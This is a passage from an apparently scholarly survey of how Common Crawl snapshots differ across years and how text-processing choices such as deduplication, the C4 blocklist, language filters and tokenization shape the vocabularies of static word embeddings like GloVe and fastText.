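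| April 2016 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| April 2017 | 2.94 | 2.91 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The October 2016 crawl was 2.4 times as large as the April 2016 crawl, so a word that kept the same share of the text would occur about 2.4 times as often. Dividing each word's count by the total number of words corrects for the size difference for common words, but a rare word may be missing from the smaller crawl.

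Page counts peaked later and then fell. Common Crawl fetched 3.45 billion pages in May 2022 and 2.14 billion in July 2026. But the average uncompressed page size, calculated by dividing each crawl's total size by its page count, grew from 91 kilobytes in August 2018 to 134 in May 2022 and 187 in July 2026. The higher cut-off for long pages since March 2025 may explain part of the last increase, but not the earlier one. These sizes include HTML code, so the number of words per page may not have grown at the same rate.

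A corpus built from several crawls also depends on how many its makers take from each year. Brandizzi, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2024), in *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family*, describe a German-led project that used 60 crawls, with 173 billion documents in total, to train language models:

| Year | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
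| Crawls used | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

More than half of these crawls come from 2018 to 2020, and only eight from the four years before. Brandizzi and colleagues suggest that Common Crawl switched to more frequent crawls after 2017. But their selection must explain part of the pattern, since they chose crawls partly for recency. They used two crawls from 2015, although Common Crawl released at least four that year, for March, April (used by Thompson and Tong), May and June.

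The time between consecutive crawls varies. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) found that twelve consecutive crawls could cover anything from 0.9 to 2.1 years. A researcher who plots a word's frequency against crawl number instead of date will therefore misjudge how fast it changes.

### Repeated pages within a crawl

More than a third of the fetches in April 2014 went to URLs that the crawler had already visited in the same crawl. The starting list had no repeats, but many URLs redirected to others that were also on the list. By 2017 Common Crawl had nearly eliminated the problem.

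A page may change during the weeks a crawl takes, so a repeated URL does not always yield a repeated page. Different URLs can also lead to the same page. In April 2016, no URL was repeated but 9.3 per cent of the pages were. Thompson and Tong trace nearly all the repeated pages in April 2014 to error messages shared by many URLs and to pages whose URLs differ only in the settings after a question mark, as is common on commercial sites. The extra copies therefore raise the counts of *error*, *found* and the vocabulary of online shops more than those of other words.

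These figures count only exact copies. Common Crawl gives each page a digest, a short code computed from its content. Correcting one spelling changes the digest, so the real amount of repeated text is higher. The improvement between 2014 and 2017 applies only to exact copies.

### Repeated pages between crawls

Common Crawl measures the overlap between two crawls by Jaccard similarity, the number of items found in both divided by the number found in either. Thompson and Tong report that the crawls of April 2014 and April 2017 overlap by an estimated 7 per cent in URLs and 0.8 per cent in pages. If the 7 per cent is a Jaccard similarity, the two crawls share about 300 million URLs, or 18 per cent of those in the 2014 crawl.

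The figure for pages is too small to measure reliably. It corresponds to about 41 million shared pages out of 5.1 billion, while the method for counting digests has an error of about 1 per cent, or 51 million. A low score also does not prove that the text is new, because changing the date in a news site's footer gives every article on the site a new digest.

Matching pages by URL gives a very different result. *CCAligned* (El-Kishky, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2019) combined 68 crawls from 2013 to 2020 to look for translated pages. It stripped prefixes such as "https://www" from the URLs and kept one document for each, which cut 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion, so each URL had appeared 5.7 times on average. Nagel's figures for the whole archive up to early 2023, 240 billion captures of 70 billion URLs, give an average of only 3.4, but they cover a longer period and he may not have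 merged URLs in the same way.

When a URL occurred more than once, El-Kishky and colleagues kept the longest document, assuming that pages sometimes lose text and sometimes gain it. This suits their search for translations, but the result can't be used to date words because the kept version can come from any of the 68 crawls. The rule also keeps identical text that appears under two URLs, and discards a shorter version that may have been completely different.

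Brandizzi and colleagues, by contrast, removed duplicates only within each crawl and language, so an English page that stayed the same throughout 2018 could enter their corpus twelve times. They did this because the combined English text was too large for their computers. They also cite research that found no benefit from removing duplicates across crawls, but that research looked at the performance of language models rather than the accuracy of word counts.

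Some sites turn up in nearly every crawl. Paris and colleagues are the Common Crawl engineers who modelled 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025 as a persistent core of domains, visited every time, and a changing shell. In their model, the share of one crawl's domains that reappears in another crawl, t steps later, is

g(t) = κ + (1 − κ) · c · αᵗ

Here κ is the core's share of all domains within the crawler's reach, c is the share of the remaining domains that each crawl visits, and α is the share of those domains that survives from one crawl to the next. As t grows, αᵗ approaches zero and g(t) approaches κ. In the data, κ is about 0.4, so roughly 40 per cent of the domains persist.

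This gives some support to comparisons across those years, but two crawls can share a domain without sharing any pages. For example, the crawler could visit wordpress.com every month and take different blogs each time. The model starts in 2020, after the donated seeds had ended, so its estimate does not apply to the crawls used to train the older embeddings.

### Why the oldest crawls look thin

*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) counts documents over a longer period. Its RedPajama-V2 dataset covers all 84 monthly crawls from 2014 to April 2023 and contains 113 billion documents in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, including duplicates across crawls. The count by date uses only the 32.8 billion documents whose wording a program trained on Wikipedia could predict best.

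The number of these documents per crawl is fairly stable from 2018 to 2023 but much lower from 2014 to 2016, by a factor of up to ten for German. Weber and colleagues removed exact duplicates, which left 20.8 billion documents. The number of unique documents dropped suddenly for the crawls from 2014 to 2017. They believe a different list of seeds explains the drop but did not test this.

Their method would have left fewer documents in the older crawls in any case, because they removed duplicates starting with the newest crawl and working backwards. Suppose crawls from 2015, 2018 and 2022 have 100 documents each, and 40 of these are the same in all three. The 2022 crawl keeps all 100, and the other two keep 60 each. In the opposite order, the 2015 crawl would keep all 100. Weber and colleagues expected such a decline and attributed only the suddenness of the drop to the seeds.

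The order of removal can't explain the low numbers *before* deduplication. The size of the crawls can't either, because April 2016 had less than half as many pages as January 2020, but not as few as a tenth. The seeds are a plausible cause. Buck complained in 2015 that blekko's list favoured English, and Common Crawl did not add its batch of .de domains until October 2016. By September 2025, German pages were instead over-represented in the crawl compared with the million most visited websites, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. The seeds are probably not the whole explanation, because the Wikipedia-based selection may also have removed more from the older crawls.

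For an English embedding, the practical risk is using word counts by year from RedPajama-V2 after deduplication. The 2015 counts would lack the pages that survived unchanged into later crawls. The remaining text would be an unrepresentative sample of 2015, made up mostly of text that later disappeared or changed.

### A test with scholarly links

Thompson and Tong wanted to know whether Common Crawl could track a change in how people use the web. They tested this with persistent identifiers, mainly the DOIs that publishers assign to journal articles so that links still work if the articles move. Their first study checked every link on every page of the April 2014 and April 2017 crawls, about 900 billion links, by running the job at night on about 100 idle computers in student labs. They corrected the total number of links for repeated URLs.

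| | April 2014 | April 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All links, corrected (billions) | 194 | 613 |
| Links through an identifier service (millions) | 30.4 | 37.9 |
| Such links per 100,000 | 16 | 6 |
| Different identifiers (millions) | 5.4 | 12.7 |

Depending on the row, persistent identifiers became slightly more common, much less common or more than twice as widespread. Trends in word use also depend on the measure. A term can occur more often in total and across a wider range of subjects while its share of the text falls, if the crawler adds billions of pages from shops or forums where nobody uses it.

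The second study added the April 2015 and April 2016 crawls and looked for DOIs in the metadata at the top of web pages. The count fell by 44 per cent, from 727,167 in 2015 to 410,603 in 2016. Most of this drop was due to the 2016 crawl being smaller, since the rate fell only from 3.44 to 3.08 per 10,000 pages. In 2017 the rate halved to 1.56. Thompson and Tong could not tell whether this was a real change because they lacked data from the surrounding months.

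More encouragingly, 62 per cent of the identifiers found in 2014 turned up again in 2017, even though almost none of the pages were the same. Popular identifiers occur on so many pages that replacing the pages hardly affects whether they appear. By the same logic, the frequency of a common word should be more stable across samples than that of a rare one, unless the new pages are of a different kind.

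Thompson and Tong conclude that neither their numbers nor their trends are reliable. They advise researchers to use crawls from 2015 onwards, when duplicate removal and documentation improved, and to count every monthly crawl over at least a year instead of picking one. The first recommendation is rather lenient, since more than 9 per cent of pages in the April 2015 and April 2016 crawls were exact repeats. The second was resource-intensive in 2018, but Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, describes less demanding methods that use each crawl's index, which takes up less than 200 gigabytes, compared with about 75 terabytes for the crawl itself.

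### Publishers that block the crawler

The study of crawler restrictions collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in September 2025. For earlier dates, back to January 2023, it used Common Crawl's stored copies, about 409,000 valid files per crawl. In 2025, 9.5 per cent of the million sites blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, while 10.6 per cent blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and 4.0 per cent blocked Google's search crawler.

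Most of the study's detailed figures are for GPTBot, so they are only a rough guide to what Common Crawl is losing. Only 4.0 per cent of shopping sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 34.2 per cent of 3,668 news outlets. Among outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check rates as highly factual, 55.4 per cent blocked it, compared with 3.7 per cent of those rated low for factual accuracy.

Sites with politically balanced audiences have also become more likely to block crawlers than sites with one-sided audiences. The study used an existing measure that scores a domain by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared it on Twitter. In September 2022, 2.6 per cent of balanced sites and 3.0 per cent of one-sided sites blocked CCBot. By 2025, 18.5 per cent of balanced sites blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7 per cent of one-sided sites, and the study reports similar results for CCBot.

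To see whether this affects the text, the study examined FineWeb, a cleaned English dataset made from Common Crawl. The share of tokens (words and pieces of words) from one-sided sites rose from 27.7 per cent in 2020 to 31.0 per cent in 2025. The study's discussion section gives much larger increases, 54.6 per cent for the left and 43.5 per cent for the right, which do not match this result. The study does not claim that blocking caused the rise, and one-sided sites may have published more.

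The study also compared which words appear in the same sentence on different kinds of site, using five million sentences from each kind. *Woman* appeared unusually often with *Black*, *White* and *trans* on left-leaning sites, and it appeared unusually often with *God*, *abortion* and *man* on right-leaning sites. As with pornography, though, a shift of three percentage points would probably matter most for words that are rare elsewhere.

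Older crawls contain pages that newer ones can no longer collect. In FineWeb-Edu, the most educational part of FineWeb, more than 20 per cent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains had barred Common Crawl from collecting by August 2025. Even so, the share of FineWeb that scores as educational enough for FineWeb-Edu, by the dataset's own scoring, rose from an average of 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since.

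### Text from machines

Recent crawls also contain text generated by language models. Brandizzi and colleagues recommend extra caution with datasets created after 2021, because AI-generated text is not always easy to detect. They excluded artificial text when they selected ready-made datasets, but they chose web crawls only by date and language. Of their 60 crawls, 11 come from 2022 and 2023.

A small amount of such text could noticeably change how often a word appears. If programs wrote 5 per cent of a crawl and used a word ten times as often as people do, its overall frequency would rise by 45 per cent. Deduplication would not remove the excess, because a language model can word the same content differently each time.

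Machine translation is an older source of machine-made text. El-Kishky and colleagues found 392 million pairs of pages that appear to be translations of each other, 100 million of which include English. There are fewer pages than pairs because a page in ten languages makes 45 pairs. They matched pages by the language codes in their URLs, which don't show whether a person or a program did the translation, so the count can't tell us how much of the English is machine-made.

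### Effects on word counts

The effects below are what one would expect from each difference if people's use of words stayed the same.

| Difference | Where it occurs | Expected effect on word counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeds mostly from blekko | Crawls of the mid-2010s | More English pages; fewer words from new sites |
| Sitemaps and European domains added | From September and October 2016 | Sudden rise in words typical of the added sites |
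| Faulty exclusion list | September 2022 to October 2023 | Fewer names and local words from the affected countries |
| Number of pages | 1.34 billion in April 2016, 3.45 billion in May 2022 | Higher raw counts in larger crawls; rare words missing from smaller ones |
| Repeated pages | Above 9 per cent in the April crawls of 2014 to 2016 | Too many words from error messages and shop pages |
| Uneven choice of crawls | OpenGPT-X, mainly 2018 to 2021 | Extra weight for those years and for pages that stay unchanged |
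| Duplicates removed from newest to oldest | RedPajama-V2 | Lower counts for old crawls, which lose their longest-lasting text |
| Publishers blocking the crawler | Increasingly since 2023 | Fewer words from factual news; more weight for shops and one-sided sites |
| AI-generated text | Mainly after 2021 | Higher counts for words that language models favour |

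## How old the text inside one crawl is

Much of the text in a 2021 crawl may be older than 2021, which is also a problem for comparing crawls by year. For example, the World Wide Web Consortium published the fifth edition of its XML specification in 2008. Common Crawl fetched the page on 13 June 2021, according to an index entry that Thompson reproduces, so a 2021 crawl contains text from 2008.

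A page has at least three dates: when someone wrote the text, when someone put it online or last edited it, and when the crawler fetched it (the capture date). These can be decades apart. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that Google Patents supplies more text than any other website to C4, the cleaned English corpus made from the April 2019 crawl. Many of its patents are scans of paper documents. A patent from 1950 could go online in 2010 and enter a crawl in 2019.

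Only the capture date is reliable, because Common Crawl's own software records it for every page. The other two depend on website owners, who may leave them out, change them or get them wrong. The dates that come with a corpus rarely show how old its text is. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports that the dates in C4 and several other web corpora show when a document entered the corpus, not when it originated. Researchers therefore have to estimate the text's age from other evidence.

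### Dates printed on the page

News sites usually put a date on each article, both in the visible text and in the page's code. *ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026) used such dates for 281,620 archived news articles to fill a gap of about two and a half weeks in GDELT, a database of world news. But 15.7 per cent of the articles gave only a day without a time, and 2.9 per cent had a capture time earlier than their stated publication time, an error that a missing or misread time zone could produce.

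Other pages are harder to date because some forums show only the month and year of a post, and 04/05/2012 means 4 May in Britain but 5 April in the United States. Barbaresi (2020) describes *htmldate*, a free program that looks for both the original date of a page and the date of its last update. If it finds only a year but the user wants a full date, it fills in the middle of that year, so a cluster of midsummer dates may come from the program.

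Even a correctly dated page may contain text from several years. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens in Google's search results. For each of 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, they searched for pages dated before the question opened. A language model read the 38,879 pages returned and judged that 33.2 per cent contained information from after that point. The share was 46.3 per cent for questions from 2021 and 26.6 per cent for those from 2025, presumably because older pages have had more time to change.

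Their examples show several ways in which this can happen:

- A database of missile launches first went online in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023.
- An article from 2016 had not changed, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page that gave 2020 as the year of its last update stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

The share in a whole crawl is probably lower, since searches about unfolding events are more likely to return pages that someone keeps up to date. But boxes of related articles are common on news sites, and Common Crawl's plain-text files include their text. An embedding trained on those files would learn from the 2023 headline and the 2016 article together.

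### The Last-Modified header

A web server can send a Last-Modified header, which gives the time when the page last changed, and Common Crawl stores it with the page. Thompson found a usable value for about 17 per cent of pages in the August 2019 crawl, or more than 500 million pages. He published the crawl's index with these times added as *Common Crawl URL index for August 2019 with Last-Modified timestamps*. Some of the dates are from before 2000, so a single crawl can include pages that last changed years before Common Crawl existed.

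For most pages, however, the header only repeats the capture date. Thompson also examined 69 million pages from a 2023 crawl, about 12 million of which had the header. More than 10 million of the headers gave a date in 2023, and only 1.3 million, or about 2 per cent of all pages in the sample, gave an earlier year. He then compared the header with the capture time for 7.4 million pages. The two times were identical for 53 per cent of them and no more than three seconds apart for 70 per cent. The servers had evidently generated these pages when the crawler requested them, so even a ten-year-old article on such a server looks new.

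In *Carbon Dating The Web*, SalahEldeen and Nelson (2013) report that some servers deliberately give a recent date so that search engines will come back often. Minor edits to a page also make its reported date more recent. The paper shows the header of a blog post from February 2012, which gives a date in February 2013.

Errors in the other direction are rarer but can be large. In the 2019 crawl, about 365,000 pages on more than 31,000 domains, mostly from Russia, Ukraine and other former Soviet countries, had the same Last-Modified time, 04:29:37 on 24 April 2005. The surrounding days had a few hundred pages each. Thompson could not find the cause and removed these pages from his analysis. Counting words by year with these pages included would have shown a false burst of Russian place names in 2005.

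### The first copy in the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, has saved copies of web pages since 1996. When a page has no better evidence of its age, researchers usually use the date the Archive first copied its URL. Dodge and colleagues dated C4 this way, using a random sample of a million URLs, though the Archive had indexed only about 65 per cent of the URLs in C4. Dodge and colleagues estimate that 92 per cent of the text dates from 2011 to 2019, roughly the decade before collection. The rest includes a "non-trivial amount" of text written 10 to 20 years before the crawl.

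The 92 per cent can only describe URLs that have a date. If so, about 60 per cent of all URLs in C4 were first archived from 2011 to 2019, about 5 per cent were archived earlier, and 35 per cent have no archived copy. The unarchived pages could be newer, since the Archive has had less time to find them, or old pages on obscure sites.

The date of the first copy also doesn't tell us the age of the text that Common Crawl collected. Suppose a company put up a page in 2005, the Archive first copied it in 2010, and the company rewrote it in 2018. The method dates the page to 2010, which is five years too late for the original text and eight years too early for the text in the 2019 crawl. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of an image dataset, correctly treats the first copy as the latest possible date that a page was created. Elazar and colleagues treat it as the *earliest* possible date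 for the collected text, which holds only if the page changed after the Archive copied it. If the page didn't change, the text is at least as old as the first copy. A researcher has to compare the two versions to know which case applies.

SalahEldeen and Nelson put the share of pages with at least one archived copy at 16 to 79 per cent, depending on where the sample of URLs comes from. The delay before the first copy ranges from a few hours to more than a year. *Who's in and who's out?* found a date for only 22.7 per cent of a million image URLs.

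Elazar and colleagues applied the method to random samples of 10,000 documents from several corpora. They found that documents from the preceding five years dominate RedPajama and OSCAR, another corpus made from Common Crawl, while C4 and others contain more from the early 2010s. But when the Archive had no earlier copy, they used the date the document entered the corpus. Pages that the Archive missed therefore count as new, which makes the corpora look younger than they are.

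### Combining clues

SalahEldeen and Nelson built a tool, Carbon Date, that estimates a page's date from its first archived copy, its Last-Modified header, the date Google crawled it, and the first time someone tweeted a link to it, shortened its URL or linked to it from another page. They tested the tool on 1,200 pages whose dates they knew. It produced an estimate for 75.9 per cent of them and the correct day for 32.8 per cent. The archives alone provided a date for 48 per cent, and the header for 11 per cent. The test pages came mainly from news sites, popular platforms and famous domains, so the tool would probably do worse on a random page from a crawl.

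A more precise approach dates each part of a page separately. In 2007, Adam Jatowt and colleagues split pages into elements and searched each page's archived copies for the first one that contained each element. The search can start with the middle copy and discard half of the remaining copies at each step, so 23,000 copies take about 15 steps. This method would date the 2016 article separately from the 2023 headline beside it, but the Archive has too few copies of most pages in a crawl for it to work.

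Programs can also guess a page's date from its wording alone. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on time in language processing, describes methods going back to 2006, including one based on words whose use rises and falls periodically. These methods don't need an archive or header, but they are risky for studying how language changes. If a program dates a page to 2010 because its words are typical of 2010, that year's vocabulary will look more distinctive than it was.

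### Old Wikipedia articles in new corpora

Wikipedia avoids most of these problems because it keeps every past version of every article, with its date. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used this record to date Wikipedia text inside the corpora that developers use to train language models. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took about 5,000 of the most edited articles and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
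2. For each article, they searched the corpus with its first 512 words and kept the ten best matches.
3. They compared each match with all the monthly versions by edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They divided this by the length of the match and accepted it as a copy of the article only if the lowest result was below 0.2.
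4. They assigned each accepted match to the month with the lowest result, and split ties equally between months.

Suppose a search for an article on a football club finds a document of 20,000 characters (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the article | Edits needed | Divided by length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2018 | 2,400 | 0.120 |
| June 2019 | 300 | 0.015 |
| March 2023 | 5,200 | 0.260 |

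The document counts as a version from June 2019, whatever its capture date.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to the first RedPajama corpus, a smaller predecessor of RedPajama-V2. The first corpus contains a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, as well as C4 and text from five crawls between 2019 and 2023. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents they found were versions from before 2023, and the largest number dated from around mid-2019. A user who knew only that the corpus included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia would expect much newer text.

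Cheng and colleagues give two causes. One is that new crawls contain old text. They report that a 2023 crawl includes many versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. Wikipedia's own site shows the current version by default, so the old versions probably come mostly from other websites that copied an article and never updated it. The RefinedWeb corpus supports this explanation. Its makers removed every page from Wikipedia's own domain, but Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia articles from other sites in it.

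The other cause is that deduplication misses copies that differ slightly. C4's deduplication was meant to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage, but two documents with the same passage survived because their spaces and line breaks differed. Other copies differ only in their citation numbers. In RedPajama, even some exact copies survived. An article on ten websites in ten slightly different versions can therefore count ten times, while the up-to-date official copy counts once.

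The 80 per cent figure reflects more than the first cause. C4 and most of the five crawls date from before 2023, so they would contain pre-2023 versions even if every page were current when the crawler fetched it. Versions from 2016 to 2018 are better evidence of the first cause, because they were already out of date when the earliest of these crawls began. The figure also depends on the choice of articles, because heavily edited articles go out of date quickly, while an old copy of an article unedited since 2016 is the same as the current one.

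Cheng and colleagues also measured how well language models predicted the monthly versions. The RedPajama model predicted versions from 2019 best, despite the 2023 copy in its training data. Static embeddings have no built-in way to score how likely a whole article is, so this test does not apply to them. The finding about the corpus still applies, because it comes from searching the text itself, and any algorithm that trains on that text will count the same old copies. However, the proportion of old versions will differ between corpora, and nobody has measured it for the crawls used to train the best-known GloVe and fastText vectors.

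### What the capture date means for a word vector

The capture date sets the latest possible date for the text, but not the earliest. The fastText vectors from the May 2017 crawl, for example, can't reflect anything people wrote after that month.

Training treats every occurrence of a word equally, whatever its age. A static vector is therefore a kind of average over all the years before the crawl, weighted by how much text from each year was still online. In a 2021 crawl, *zoom* would appear near *meeting* and *call* in recent text and near *lens* and *camera* in both recent and older text, and all of these neighbours would shape its one vector.

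New kinds of writing also take time to change a crawl. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 24 per cent of pages in the August 2026 crawl contain text that AI wrote or edited. This share covers all pages with enough text, including those people wrote years earlier. It rose by 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025, although the company Graphite found a roughly stable share among newly published English articles from early 2025 to early 2026. The share in the whole crawl can keep rising while the share among new articles is stable, because new pages join and replace older ones.

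The same delay affects comparisons with statistics for a single year. Caliskan and colleagues compared GloVe vectors with 2015 job statistics, but the vectors came from text that was online by 2014, some of it probably much older. A job that had recently attracted more women could therefore still have been associated with men in the vectors. The high correlation they found suggests that this did not matter much for most of the occupations. The delay is a bigger problem when comparing vectors from two crawls to see whether a stereotype has weakened. Old text in the later crawl would hide part of the change, and new seeds could make the vectors differ even if the language had not changed.

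## How web text becomes an embedding's vocabulary

Common Crawl stores web pages, but a training program takes a sequence of separate words as input. The software that converts the pages into words discards much of the text, and its rules determine which words can have a vector. Two teams that start from the same crawl can therefore end up with different vocabularies.

To see what each step does, take an invented page from a small hospital's website. It has five lines of text:

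1. *Home About Contact*
2. *Meet our team*
3. *Bienvenue*
4. *Tom Rose is a midwife. He joined the hospital in 2015 after working as a paramedic, and he also teaches antenatal classes.*
5. *We use cookies to give you the best experience on our website. By continuing to browse the site, you agree to our use of cookies.*

### Extracting the text and finding its language

The first step is to remove the HTML code. *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (Grave et al., 2018) skips this step by using Common Crawl's plain-text (WET) files for May 2017, about 24 terabytes. Such a file would contain all five lines of the hospital page.

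Since some pages mix languages, Grave and colleagues identified the language of each line separately. Their classifier uses sequences of two to four characters and recognizes 176 languages. They kept a line only if it had more than 100 characters and the classifier's confidence was at least 0.8. The menu, the heading and the French greeting are too short, so only lines 4 and 5 remain. The same rule removes most captions, headlines and one-line forum replies, so the corpus loses much of the web's short, conversational writing. *CCNet* (2019), a later pipeline for preparing Common Crawl text, follows fastText in using this kind of classifier to sort the crawl by language.

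In *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017), Mikolov, Grave and colleagues processed the same crawl differently to make English vectors. They selected whole documents with a unigram language model, which gives each word a probability based only on how common it is. English pages score well because they are full of common English words. Mikolov and colleagues also used the model to discard "low quality" pages, but don't give the cut-off or describe the model's training text. A page full of slang, surnames or misspellings would presumably score worse than a news article.

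After these steps and deduplication, 630 billion words remained. They must have come from far fewer than the 2.96 billion pages that Bailey and colleagues, who used fastText vectors as evidence about humanity, report alongside that word count. The page count covers the whole crawl in every language, while the word count covers only the text that Mikolov and colleagues kept.

### Removing repeated text

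The cookie notice on the hospital page also appears on thousands of other sites. To remove such repeats, Grave and colleagues computed a hash (a short numerical code) for every line and deleted lines whose code had already appeared. This removed 37 per cent of the crawl data and 21 per cent of the Wikipedia text they also used. The cookie notice now appears only once in the corpus, so *cookies* and *browse* lose most of their co-occurrences. Tom Rose's line stays because it is unique.

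The method may also have deleted some unique lines. Grave and colleagues used Java's standard text hash, which has only about 4.3 billion possible values. The Russian corpus had 103 billion tokens after deduplication. If lines averaged 50 tokens, that is about 2 billion lines, so towards the end nearly half of all new lines would have matched an earlier line's hash by accident. They report very few such matches, which is hard to reconcile with this estimate unless the lines were much longer.

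Mikolov and colleagues removed repeated sentences instead. As a side effect, their corpus no longer reflects how often people make short, common statements. If *He is a doctor.* occurs 9,000 times in a crawl and *She is a doctor.* 1,000 times, each sentence counts once after deduplication, even though different people may have written every copy. The overall effect is probably small, because longer sentences about doctors mostly differ from each other and so survive.

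Mikolov and colleagues write that deduplication significantly improved their vectors, but they don't show by how much, because every model in their comparison uses deduplicated text. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen had already deduplicated the archive to reduce boilerplate in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl* (2014), which left 975 billion English tokens. Pennington, Socher and Manning do not describe deduplicating the web text for their 2014 GloVe vectors. If they did not, a notice that appeared on a million pages was counted a million times.

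### C4's filters and its word blocklist

Google used stricter rules to turn the April 2019 crawl into C4. It dropped lines that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. It also dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or that a language detector gave less than a 0.99 probability of being English. Another rule deleted lines with phrases such as *use cookies*, which would leave only the two sentences about Tom Rose on the hospital page. C4 would then drop the whole page, including its mention of the midwife, because it had fewer than five sentences.

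Google then removed every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, which had originally served to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without this blocklist:

| Version | Pages (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English pages, no other filters | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 | 198 |
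| All filters | 365 | 156 |

After the other filters had removed 86 per cent of the tokens, the blocklist removed 30 million pages, or 8 per cent of the remaining pages and 21 per cent of the remaining tokens. These pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. Long pages are more likely to be removed because a single listed word is enough to remove a page. If one word in 50,000 were on the list, a page of 500 words would have a 1 per cent chance of removal and a page of 5,000 words nearly 10 per cent.

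Most of the removed pages were not pornography. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 into 50 groups by their wording, and only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list includes *sex*, so the filter would remove a longer hospital page with advice about sex during pregnancy.

Among 22 kinds of reference to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed along with their pages. Dodge and colleagues read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned *lesbian* or *gay*. Most contained the kind of offensive or sexual material that Google wanted to exclude, but 22 per cent of the pages with *lesbian* and 36 per cent of those with *gay* did not. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

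The blocklist also affected dialects unequally. Dodge and colleagues labelled pages with a model that had learned from 60 million tweets and US census data:

| Dialect assigned by the model | Pages removed by the blocklist (%) |
| --- | --- |
| African American English | 42 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32 |
| White-aligned English | 6.2 |
| Other | 7.2 |

In the finished C4, only 0.07 per cent of pages are in African American English and 0.09 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English. The blocklist is not the main reason for these small shares, since the removal rates imply that African American English made up only about 0.11 per cent of pages before the blocklist was applied. The crawl or the earlier filters may have left out many pages in these dialects, or a dialect model trained on tweets may label most edited prose as white-aligned, whoever wrote it.

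Dodge and colleagues counted pages and did not train vectors. But an embedding trained only on C4 would have almost no data for *sex*, and its vector for *lesbian* would come entirely from pages with no blocklisted words. That vector would lose pornographic contexts, which might make its associations less hostile, but it would also lose medical and personal ones. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web text. The 2014 GloVe vectors and fastText's crawl vectors predate C4, so they are not affected, but the 2024 GloVe web vectors take about a quarter of their text from C4.

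### Splitting text into words

A program called a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which include numbers and punctuation marks as well as words. Tom Rose's line becomes *Tom*, *Rose*, *is*, *a*, *midwife*, a full stop, *He* and so on. Each distinct token is a candidate for the vocabulary.

A vocabulary built from web text can include several variants of a word as separate entries. fastText's *Word vectors for 157 languages* lists the ten nearest neighbours of *hello* in its English vectors. They include *heyyyy*, *heyyyyy* and *Heyyyyy*, as well as *hellow*, *hellooo* and three forms of *hello* with a full stop or hyphen still attached. Occurrences of these words are all evidence about how people greet each other, but they contribute to the vector for *hello* only through any spelling they share with it.

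Machine errors can also enter the vocabulary, because a misspelling that recurs often enough gets its own vector. Dodge and colleagues note that the software used to convert C4's scanned patents to text makes predictable spelling mistakes and sometimes misses whole words.

Mikolov and colleagues also joined some neighbouring words into single tokens, such as *New_York*. Their program looked for pairs that occur together unusually often and merged them half of the time, so that some occurrences still counted towards the separate words. It repeated this five or six times to build longer phrases. Accuracy on a test of analogies rose from 76 to 80 per cent. If the program joined *male* and *nurse*, about half of the occurrences of *male nurse* would no longer shape the vector for *nurse*.

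### Capital letters

Some teams convert all text to lowercase before counting words. The surname *Rose* then shares an entry with the flower and the past tense of *rise*, and *US* merges with *us*. Without lowercasing, the names stay separate, but ordinary words such as *He* and *he* also get separate entries and vectors.

Capitalization matters for bias tests because word lists usually contain only one form of each word. The WEAT for science and arts lists *he* and *she* in lowercase, so running it on the cased 840-billion-token GloVe vectors leaves out the vectors for *He* and *She*, which mostly come from the beginnings of sentences. The same test includes *Einstein*, *NASA* and *Shakespeare*, which the program will not find in a lowercase vocabulary unless they are lowercased first.

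### The cut-off for rare words

Most distinct tokens in a web corpus appear too few times to produce a useful vector. Developers therefore set either a minimum count for each word or a maximum vocabulary size. If *midwife* makes the cutoff and *antenatal* does not, only *midwife* gets a vector, even though the corpus contains both words.

When a vocabulary is limited to a fixed number of words, a word can drop out because other words became more common. Grave and colleagues limited each vocabulary to the 200,000 most frequent words and measured the share of analogy questions it covered. Adding the crawl to Wikipedia lowered coverage from 93.9 to 90.4 per cent in Spanish and from 69.5 to 63.4 per cent in Polish, but raised it from 88.1 to 92.5 per cent in French. Where coverage fell, the lost test words were still in the text, but web vocabulary had pushed them out of the top 200,000.

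The size of a full vocabulary also depends on the language. The German crawl text had 19.8 million distinct words in 66 billion tokens, while the Spanish text had 10.6 million in 72 billion. German compounds such as *Tischtennis* are written as one word, which probably explains much of the difference.

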